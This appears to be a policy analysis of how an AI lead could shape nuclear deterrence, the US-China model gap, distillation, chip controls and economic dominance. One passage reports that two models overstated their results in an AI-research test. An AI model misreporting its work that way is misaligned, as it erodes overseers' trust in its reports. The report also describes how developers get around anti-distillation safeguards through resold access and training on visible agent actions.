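The runner-up could also use AI to find and repair flaws in its own networks. Haigh said models that anyone can download are four to six months behind the frontier and will probably match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027. A state relying on such a model would still be exposed for some months to flaws that only the leader's AI could find, and old military systems may take longer than that to fix.

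### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose the runner-up has 100 launchers and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. On average, one launcher would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the leader has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of destroying all 100, so the attack would fail to disarm the runner-up almost two times in three.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of 10 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 300 survives |
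|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Missile defence improves the leader's odds. If each launcher carries one missile and the leader can shoot down nine out of ten, each missile's chance of getting through falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The chance that none of the 100 gets through then rises from 37 to 90 per cent, which is why Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the plan workable. It helps much less against a surviving submarine with 200 warheads, since about 20 would still arrive.

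The 37 per cent chance that no launcher survives assumes that the launchers fail independently. If all 100 instead used the same communications software, the leader might find a flaw with a 99 per cent chance of disabling them all at once. Each launcher would still have a 1 per cent chance of surviving, and the average number of survivors would still be one. But the launchers would survive or fail together, so the chance that none survived would be 99 per cent.

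Real arsenals fall somewhere between these cases. Submarines of one class have the same propellers, and launchers of one type may use the same radios and follow the same routines. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worry that AI could find weaknesses faster than the United States can modify its weapons, since even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They recommend a wide variety of weapons, so that an enemy can't defeat them all in the same way, though they acknowledge that building this variety could start an arms race. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each of three unrelated systems, it has a 73 per cent chance of disabling all three, and with six systems the chance falls to 53 per cent.

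A shared flaw is also dangerous for the attacker to rely on, because if the attack fails, all 100 launchers can retaliate. The attacker's own AI may have such flaws too, since a dummy truck that fools it once will probably fool it everywhere.

The number of surviving weapons needed to deter an attack is a political question, and Winter-Levy describes a long dispute about it. Most academic theorists think that if AI let the United States destroy 90 per cent of Russia's weapons, the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating, so little would have changed. US governments have generally preferred what they call damage limitation, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A runner-up facing a government that thinks this way needs more surviving weapons to be safe, because that government might take risks in a crisis even without being sure of disarming the runner-up.

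### What the leader's AI could not know

Fearon tries to identify limits that would apply to any AI, however intelligent. It would have to obey the laws of physics. It could not predict a random choice, so a commander who chose a plan by tossing a coin in private could keep the choice secret at least until the order went out. The AI would also lack much of the information needed to predict how a complicated event would unfold. Nobody could rehearse a disarming strike, either. An air traffic system improves because it handles real flights every day, but thousands of steps in a first strike would have to work together on the first attempt.

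These limits make it hard for a leader to know that an attack would succeed, but they don't show that it would fail. Choosing a submarine's route at random makes its next position hard to predict, but doesn't hide it once a sensor has found it. Being unable to rehearse the attack would be more likely to stop a cautious president than one who believed that war was coming anyway. A secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, according to Pimpale. The United States did not attempt such a strike, which would have left about 14 silos intact if the attack on each had a 99 per cent chance of success.

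Pimpale thinks later improvements in missile accuracy remove one reason not to strike first. More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. But a lower death toll wouldn't make the strike more likely to succeed. Fearon doubts that leaders would often see enough political gain in a first strike to justify the risk.

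Edward Geist of RAND goes further than Fearon. By Fearon's account, Geist argues that combining the readings of so many sensors is computationally intractable, meaning that no computer, however advanced, could do it in a reasonable time. Winter-Levy is unsure he would go that far. Problems that are intractable in their hardest form are often manageable in ordinary cases, and the leader would have to solve only the case it faced. But the runner-up can make that case harder. If it hides 100 real launchers among 900 dummies, and the leader's AI mistakes 1 per cent of the real ones for dummies, one launcher escapes attack on average. If the attacks on the rest are 99 per cent reliable, about two launchers survive in total. The chance that none survive is 13 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the AI had identified every real launcher.

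Geist also argues that AI will help the side that is hiding. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes possible methods, such as inserting fake images into a satellite's feed and using underwater drones to imitate the sound of a missile submarine. A runner-up a few months behind could probably do much of this. If it were years behind, the leader's AI might detect these tricks, and the runner-up would then depend on simpler methods such as tunnels and air gaps. Geist is unsure whether widespread deception would make the world more stable. A leader that trusted nothing it saw would be slower to attack, but both sides might arm more heavily because neither could tell how strong the other was.

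Winter-Levy thinks much depends on whether the leader turns better AI into a military advantage faster than its rival can adapt. If progress is gradual, he expects the rival to keep up, because it can use cheap methods and the attacker has to succeed everywhere at once. After a very fast takeoff, there might be dangerous periods when the rival had not yet caught up. Even then, the leader's armed forces would need time to test what the AI had produced, and he thinks this would take much longer than the breakthrough.

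The leader also has to decide whether to reveal what it has built. Pimpale notes that a rival might give in without a war if it were shown that it could not retaliate, but it would also learn what it needed to counter. Keeping the ability secret avoids that problem, but a secret ability can't pressure a rival into giving in. The leader could benefit from it only by attacking, with all the risks of being wrong about whether it would work.

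### Why fear of being disarmed is dangerous in itself

Neither the leader nor the runner-up can test whether a disarming attack would work, so the runner-up may act on suspicion alone. Pimpale expects governments to respond years before anyone finishes building the systems he describes.

A state that falls behind could respond by building more weapons. Suppose it wants ten launchers to survive an attack on average, and comes to fear that the leader's chance of destroying each one has risen from 90 to 99 per cent. It now needs 1,000 launchers instead of 100. The leader may see this tenfold build-up as preparation for a first strike and respond by buying more interceptors, which would seem to confirm the runner-up's original fear. If AI has made interceptors cheaper than missiles, the runner-up will also pay more than the leader in each round of the build-up.

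A quicker response is launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. Missiles already launched can't be destroyed in their silos, so this might preserve deterrence even if nothing on the ground would survive. But land-based missiles take only about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and submarines close to the coast can strike sooner. Leaders might have a few minutes to decide whether a warning was genuine, and there have been several false alarms. If the policy added even a 0.5 per cent chance of accidental nuclear war each year, the added risk over 20 years would be about 10 per cent. AI-assisted hacking would make the decision harder, because leaders would also have to consider whether someone had tampered with the warning.

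A state that fears an attack on its leaders may let lower-ranking officers launch its weapons, or set them to launch automatically. Goldstein and Salib think AI could push more nuclear states to do this, which would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. North Korea said in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", according to the Modern War Institute. Smaller precautions also carry risks. Missile trucks that drive faster to avoid satellites crash more often, and submarines that communicate less are harder to call back.

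Fearon worries less about a planned first strike than about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

Pimpale mentions a treaty that would limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but he doubts that a leader would agree to give up its advantage. He may underrate what the leader would get in return. A rival with its missiles on hair-trigger alert could destroy the leader's cities by mistake, so the leader also benefits if that rival feels secure. As an easier first step, Lalwani suggests that officials be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon that their country must have first.

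### Large, small and absent arsenals

A state is harder to disarm if its weapons are in many places and an attacker would need a different method to destroy each kind. The number of warheads is a poor measure of this. Two hundred warheads on one submarine are all in one place, so they count as one launcher in the table above.

Russia has a large and varied arsenal but hardly any frontier AI, while China has only about 600 warheads but a strong AI industry. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, which could use its own AI to protect its forces and develop new ones. It argues that Russia's arsenal would mainly give it time, which it could do little with unless it had good AI. Fearon and Winter-Levy think Russia has better prospects because many of the countermeasures are simple. Who is right depends on whether decoys, tunnels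 and air gaps would keep working as AI improved over another ten or twenty years, and no test in 2026 comes close to settling that.

Small arsenals are in more danger. Fearon uses North Korea to show that a poor country can deter a superpower, but if such a country had ten launchers and a 99 per cent chance of losing each, the chance that any survived would be only about 10 per cent. The threat might also come from a country without nuclear weapons, such as South Korea, which already plans to attack the North's missiles with conventional weapons. The Modern War Institute article raises the question of what would happen if South Korea obtained much better AI for tracking those missiles.

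Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and states usually have only some of their submarines at sea at any time. An attacker that caught the rest in port might have to find just one or two at sea. But Britain's allies give it some protection that North Korea lacks. China could not safely disarm only the United States, for example, because Britain and France might retaliate. An attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of disarming each of the three would have a 73 per cent chance of disarming them all.

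Some states without nuclear weapons rely on an ally's arsenal for protection. If a rival's AI lead put that arsenal at risk, these states could lose their protection before the ally lost its own. An American president who expected only 20 or 30 per cent of the country's weapons to survive a first strike might still retaliate for an attack on Los Angeles, but would be less willing to threaten nuclear war over Tokyo or Seoul.

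## Whether a party that falls behind can catch up

A leader would probably need years to build weapons that could disarm a nuclear rival, and a runner-up only a few months behind would have equally good AI long before then. China has stayed that close most of the time since 2023, with far less computing power than the United States. How it managed this matters to both countries, because methods that rely on American models or chips may fail if the United States slows down or cuts China off.

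### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have taken seven months on average to reach the same level, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

For much of 2026 the gap between open and closed models seemed to be closing. In July the UK AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In September Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind. It used data from METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured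 by how many hours a skilled person would need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's calculation that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would have caught up within a year.

By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. American companies had released stronger models, and the best scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might grow to nine months. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests since September, so this 18-point gap is not directly comparable with the three-point gap that Mozilla had reported. A trend that one round of releases can reverse is a poor basis for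 a forecast. The seven-month average is a safer one, though it also covers years when the field was different.

Small differences in scores can be misleading too. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in April, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Two models that can solve nearly everything on a test will have close scores even if one is much better at harder problems.

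All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, pointed out in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter would therefore add about two months to the American lead, bringing the average to about nine. A runner-up has particular reason to worry about these models because the leader can already use them for research or hacking.

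### How much of the lead copying recovers

The American advantage in computing power is much larger than the gap between the models suggests. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, IFP looked at how models had improved with computing power and concluded that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated, partly from experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its R1 model, that Chinese developers recover about six and a half months through unauthorised distillation. That leaves a lead of about six and a half months, close to the measured gap.

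Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months. Distillation would then help Chinese developers about as much as having four times as many chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from particular cases of distillation. Its rough estimate was that distillation could let a developer manage with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

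These estimates are rough. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) put the American advantage in computing power at tenfold and the lead at about eight months. It cited an industry estimate that countering unauthorised distillation could add another seven months. That agrees with the later calculation, but IFP published both, and American AI companies benefit from the idea that their competitors succeed by copying. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers gain more than six and a half months from following the United States, because distillation is only one way of doing so.

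### Ways to follow a leader

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a runner-up skip much of the most expensive part of training. That part is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from its successes. Such techniques took about a twentieth of American companies' computing resources in early 2024 and now take more than half, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. One small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

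A copy performs worse if it is much smaller than the original model. Epoch AI reports that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition, while a copy nearly as large scored 72.6 per cent and one about a twenty-fifth of R1's size scored 28.9 per cent. Developers therefore still need many chips to get the most out of copying.

A runner-up can also save money by waiting. Frontier companies pay high prices for new datasets and for the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but suppliers often sell the same material to more buyers at lower prices some months later. In ChinaTalk's example, a company that waits might pay a tenth of the original price and spend the savings on something else.

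Ideas spread through published research, gossip and researchers who change jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several other developers followed within months. But the leader can also learn from the runner-up. Epoch AI doubts that shared ideas help companies with little computing power much more than they help those with a lot.

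Theft could close the gap much faster. Fist and colleagues write that well-resourced, state-backed hackers can already steal a model's weights and that AI companies cannot prevent it. A thief would get the whole model at once, without having to collect its answers. But a thief with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could run far fewer copies and would struggle to train the next model as quickly. It might catch up at first, then fall behind again over the following year.

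Finally, a runner-up can get the leader's chips. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. But the American advantage in access to computing power was much smaller, because Chinese companies bought some American chips legally, smuggled others, rented more in foreign data centres and may have used intermediaries to order chips from foreign factories. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that it rented in Thailand.

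Staying close behind is easier than overtaking. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another, while Hindustan Times compares them to a water-skier behind a speedboat. The comparisons differ because the cyclist can use the saved energy to sprint past at the end, whereas the water-skier can't pass the boat. Copying alone cannot put a developer in front, because once it draws level it has nothing better to copy, though the money it saves could pay for original research. ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming seems to agree with the water-skier comparison. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader.

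Slowing down, withholding models and cutting off access would affect these methods differently.

| Method | If the leader slows down | If the leader withholds new models | If the leader cuts off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the leader's outputs | There is less that is new to copy | Only older models are available | The follower gets much less data, as long as the safeguards work |
| Buying training material later | Fewer new datasets appear | Little changes | Suppliers would also have to stop selling |
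| Learning the leader's methods | There are fewer new methods to learn | It is harder to see what is possible | Research papers and job changes still spread ideas |
| Stealing models | There is less that is new to steal | Unreleased models become more attractive targets | Hackers can still try |
| Using the leader's chips | The follower may find chips easier to get | Little changes | The follower must rely on stockpiles, smuggling and its own chips |

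### The attempt to cut China off

The United States began to test the last column of this table in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI hid their models' full reasoning and tightened their checks for customers collecting answers to train other models on. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now harvest 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI's new measures cut testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

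Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and points out that a company can't hide everything a model does. When Claude writes software on a customer's computer, the customer sees which files it edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese developer can train on those actions and check that the code works without seeing the reasoning behind it.

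The safeguards seem to have slowed some Chinese companies. Z.ai planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because of the safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This is better evidence than American accusations that copying matters, although it comes from unnamed sources. The delay doesn't rule out original work, since Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, a much smaller model that the company says can match far larger ones because of its design.

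Chip controls may have a larger but slower effect. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings expects limits on distillation to delay updates to existing models first, and the loss of rented chips to affect mainly the large training runs for the next generation. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power.

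ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power, but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. If each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months of progress, losing that third should set China back only about two months. The effect could be larger because a frontier training run needs many chips working together, and rented chips sit in much bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The effect also depends on enforcement, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain. The Commerce Department will decide on licences case by case and has not published the factors it will consider.

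China's computing power would still grow without rented chips. IFP had forecast that it would nearly double in 2027, from the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to 8.8 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Rented chips were to provide 2.8 million of the 8.8 million, so losing them would leave about 6 million. Nearly half of that would be American-designed chips already in China or still to arrive, so tighter rules on sales and smuggling could reduce it further. Huawei plans to sell a new training chip in early 2027, but a shortage of advanced memory limits how many it can make.

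The controls could also change which Chinese companies survive. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai lose money and need new models to attract investors. A long delay could ruin a start-up without ending China's pursuit of the frontier.

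### If the United States slowed down

Amodei would limit a slowdown to the length of the democracies' lead, which assumes that China would keep advancing at its present speed. ChinaTalk's December analysis considers what would happen if part of that speed came from following the United States. It assumes that China is now six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American progress to draw on.

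ChinaTalk concludes that if the US government slowed development by limiting companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate research, the United States would lose a substantial part of its lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a large cut in chips causes a proportionally smaller delay.

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. If American companies gave up half their computing power, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, and their lead from chips alone would fall from 13 months to a little under ten. If Chinese developers still closed half of that lead by copying, the actual lead would fall from six and a half months to about five. On the same assumptions, if American progress stopped, Chinese companies would take 13 months to catch up, because they would gradually run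 out of new things to copy. If they could keep up their present speed without copying, they would take six and a half months.

Many safety rules would cost far less than this. Scott Alexander estimates on Astral Codex Ten that testing and disclosure rules like those California and New York have considered would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training. A company that offset this by using 2 per cent less computing power would lose about three days.

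ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make American companies test new models for longer before releasing them, without slowing development. If this delayed releases by six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each new model, so their own models might be delayed by about as much. The gap between the two countries' public models would hardly change, but the American companies would be further ahead with their unreleased models.

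If copying recovers only half the distance to the best public American model, the public and private gaps would move in opposite directions. The best public model would be six months behind the best private one. On their own, Chinese developers would be 13 months behind the private frontier and seven behind the best public model. Copying would bring them three and a half months closer, leaving them nine and a half months behind the private frontier but only three and a half behind the public one. Anyone judging by public tests would think China was gaining, although the true American lead had grown from six and a half months to nine and a half. American politicians might then end the delay out of fear that China was catching up. Beijing, meanwhile, would know less about the AI it might have to face.

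These examples assume that Chinese companies would not change how they work. With less to copy, they might do more original research, and the government might give them more money and electricity. Spies might also try harder to steal unreleased American models. A slowdown would therefore probably shrink the American lead more than the examples suggest, but less than it would if Chinese progress were independent of American progress.

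Even a good estimate of the cost would not show how much slowdown Americans would accept. Qian, the GovAI researcher, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If people always want a larger lead than the current one, measuring the gap can't make them comfortable with slowing down.

### What a gap of seven months means

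A runner-up that stays seven months behind can still fall further behind in ability. Fist and colleagues cite METR data from January 2026 showing that the length of software tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead of its rival can handle tasks twice as long. In November, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A seven-month lead then means tasks about 3.8 times as long (2^(7/3.6)). If the doubling time halved again, to 1.8 months, the same lead would mean tasks about 15 times as long.

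Public models in November could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. At the current doubling time, a runner-up seven months behind would manage about seven hours, or roughly one working day instead of more than three. At the faster rate, it would manage less than two hours, even though it would still be seven months behind.

Progress looks steadier on Epoch AI's index, where the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a seven-month lag is a gap of about eight points, whether the runner-up scores 130 or 150. Neither scale directly measures military or economic power. An eight-point gap may hardly matter for most office work, but it could determine whether a model can break into a network like Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded.

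The seven-month figure also describes the past. It measures how long ago the leader was where the runner-up is now, not how long the runner-up will take to reach the leader's present position. If losing foreign chips halved the speed of Chinese progress, Chinese developers would need 14 months to match today's best American model. The Americans would continue to advance in the meantime, so the lag would by then have doubled to 14 months.

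### Whether AI makes a lead grow

A leader could pull away permanently if its better AI let it do research faster than the runner-up. AI already does a substantial share of that research. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models. Claude also wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September, according to an October securities filing.

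When AI does a share of the work, the speed of research can rise by more than that share. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people needed as long as before for the rest, a project would take 74 per cent of the original time, and research would go about 35 per cent faster. Over a year, the leader would gain about four months on a runner-up that had no such help. If AI did 90 per cent, research would go ten times as fast. A runner-up might therefore see only a modest change for a long time and then fall behind quickly as AI took over the last tasks that require people.

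Google DeepMind gave a more reassuring account in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. It credited the above-trend performance of its Gemini 4 Argon model to greater investment and computing power. If this is right, a runner-up still needs chips most, and a country that can get enough of them need not fear that AI researchers it cannot match will leave it behind. Yet in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's head, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the situation changed quickly or he was using the term more loosely.

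An experiment that Epoch AI published in October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested an ability closer to what a leader would need. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

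If new methods still come mainly from people, a runner-up can learn them when those people publish or change jobs. But the test covered only one research problem, and a leader does not need AI to invent everything. Fist and colleagues cite another project, on an open problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar time. AI could also speed up a laboratory's work by running many experiments that people had thought of.

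Faster research should eventually produce faster progress in the models. METR's shorter doubling time fits that prediction, at least for software tasks. But Fist and colleagues report that Epoch AI's broader index showed no recent acceleration as of August, while Anthropic's own measurements showed a faster trend after its Mythos models. They also warn that fully automated research might do no more than maintain the current rate of progress if experiments keep needing more computing power or useful ideas become harder to find.

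The runner-up can automate its research too. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied leading models most in software engineering, the skill that AI research relies on most. About 13 million of the 16 million suspicious exchanges with Claude that Anthropic disclosed in February came from a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax that focused on autonomous coding. A copied model can therefore help build the runner-up's next one, just as the original helps the leader. The leader would still have more chips, an advantage that Anthropic expects to compound as AI takes over the research.

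If the American lead grows in 2027, the reason may be hard to identify. AI might be speeding up American research, but the crackdown on distillation and the loss of rented chips would also slow China down. A runner-up could respond to the crackdown by building more chips and doing more original research. But those measures might not be enough if the leader's research were accelerating faster than the runner-up's.

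## Whether a leader can dominate a rival it does not attack

A leader that never learns how to disarm its rival, and does not want to invade it, might still come to decide the rival's trade policy, its alliances and which AI its ministries use. The runner-up would survive but lose its independence. The leader could try threats. It could also grow until the rival hardly mattered, make the rival depend on its technology, or infiltrate the rival's computers and politics.

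### What nuclear superiority has won

The best evidence about threats comes from nuclear weapons, which also gave a few states an overwhelming military advantage. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of whether that advantage wins disputes, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Kroenig (2013) examined 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He divided them into 52 observations, one for each state's contest with each opponent, and checked whether the state with more warheads was more likely to achieve its basic goals. States with the larger arsenal achieved their goals more than half the time, and states with the smaller arsenal less than a fifth of the time. Kroenig's explanation resembles Fearon's auction of risk, in which the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war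 can hold out longer. Kroenig also found some evidence that having more at stake helps.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examines compellence, the use of threats to make another state change its behaviour rather than to deter it from doing something new. Its data cover more than 200 compellent threats of military force between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear-armed states got what they demanded about a fifth of the time and other states about a third of the time. After allowing for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons gave no advantage. They argue that a threat tends to work if the state making it could seize what it wants, or would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because they would ruin any territory in dispute and expose the state that used them to worldwide condemnation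 and perhaps retaliation.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. In Kroenig's study, a state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for a change, which are harder to win. Kroenig also compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, and some of their cases took place before anyone had them. Both results could be true, since nuclear weapons might be a poor way to extract concessions even if a bigger arsenal helps in a standoff between two nuclear powers.

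Kroenig also had few cases to work with. Each pair of opponents appears twice in his data, once from each side, so the 52 observations contain only 26 pairs, and several pairs come from the same crisis. Even in the most famous case, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, it is unclear what decided the outcome. The United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which withdrew its missiles. But the United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, promised not to invade the island, and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that such crises follow several logics, which would help explain why the results change with the choice of cases and the way researchers code them.

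In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) point to a deeper problem, that states choose which crises to enter. Suppose a strong state has ten disputes with weaker ones. In eight, the weaker state gives way before anyone makes a public threat, so no crisis appears in the data. In the other two, the weaker state cares enough to resist, and wins. A researcher would record two crises and two defeats for the strong state, although it got its way in eight of the ten disputes. Statistics on crises can therefore leave out the quiet concessions that a runner-up has most reason to fear. *Standoffs*, a chapter of a later book by Sechser and Fuhrmann, describes a similar view, held by some scholars, that nuclear weapons give a state influence even when it never mentions them.

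If Kroenig is right, a lead in AI would help in a nuclear crisis mainly by limiting the damage to the leader. *Survivability not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, takes up the same question but emphasizes whether weapons would survive an attack. This view is more favorable to a runner-up, because hiding 100 missiles is cheaper than matching 1,000.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasoning is less comforting for the runner-up. They think nuclear threats fail because carrying them out would do so much harm to the state that made them, but a leader in AI could cut off a country's access to software or disrupt its ports with a cyberattack at little harm to itself. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons limit such coercion only when vital interests are at stake. Much of a country's independence is not a vital interest in this sense, including its trade rules, technical standards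 and choice of allies.

### Four years of American monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This is the closest historical case of one state holding a decisive technology alone, and the United States won few concessions from the Soviet Union.

Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, but the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made no important concessions. In 1946 the United States proposed to put nuclear technology under international control and to give up its own bombs once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and kept working on a bomb. Stalin also tightened his hold on eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union cut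 the roads and railways to West Berlin. President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. People associated the B-29 with the atomic bomb, although these aircraft could not carry one. The blockade lasted almost 11 months, and Stalin ended it only after an airlift showed that the Western powers could supply the city indefinitely.

The American nuclear monopoly may have achieved more than this suggests. Soviet troops left northern Iran in May 1946, Stalin stopped pressing his demand for bases in the Turkish straits, and his forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin. He might have acted more boldly against an opponent without the bomb. But the United States also had a powerful navy and the world's largest economy, and nobody can separate their effects from the bomb's.

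The poor results had practical causes. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating a country the size of the Soviet Union. The Red Army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb again, and Stalin had good reason to act as if it didn't frighten him.

A leader in AI would face some of the difficulties Truman faced with the atomic bomb, since its rival could also hide its fear and threaten the leader's allies. But the leader could use its AI every day without killing anyone. It could also punish small offences, which Truman could not do with a weapon as destructive as the atomic bomb. For example, it could withdraw one model from one of the rival's ministries for a week.

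### Growing until the rival hardly counts

A leader might be able to dominate a rival without threats if its economy became large enough. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without breaking any international norm. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) raises the milder question of whether AI might divide countries as the Industrial Revolution did, when the industrialising nations left the rest behind.

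Suppose the leader produces 25 per cent of the world's output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. The leader's output starts at a third of everyone else's combined, and that ratio rises by about 26 per cent a year (1.30 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 1.26). The leader passes 50 per cent of world output in under five years, once the ratio has tripled. It reaches 90 per cent in about 14 years (ln 27 ÷ ln 1.26), once the ratio has grown 27-fold and the leader produces nine times as much as everyone else.

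In this example, the other countries are about 50 per cent richer after 14 years than at the start. But a runner-up that began with 17 per cent of world output now has just over 2 per cent, and the leader's economy is 38 times as large as the runner-up's. If the runner-up spends 2 per cent of its income on its armed forces, the leader can match that with about 0.05 per cent of its own.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If AI raises the leader's growth to only 6 per cent, the leader needs about 115 years to reach 90 per cent. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares nine published forecasts of AI's effect on growth, and the most sceptical describe a world hardly different from today's. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

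He thinks growth could still keep accelerating, because AGI would let a country turn its output into more workers. At present, a richer country can build more factories but can't quickly add people to run them. If machines could do all the work, a country could use its extra output to add labour, which would produce still more output. In the simplest version of this idea, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy.

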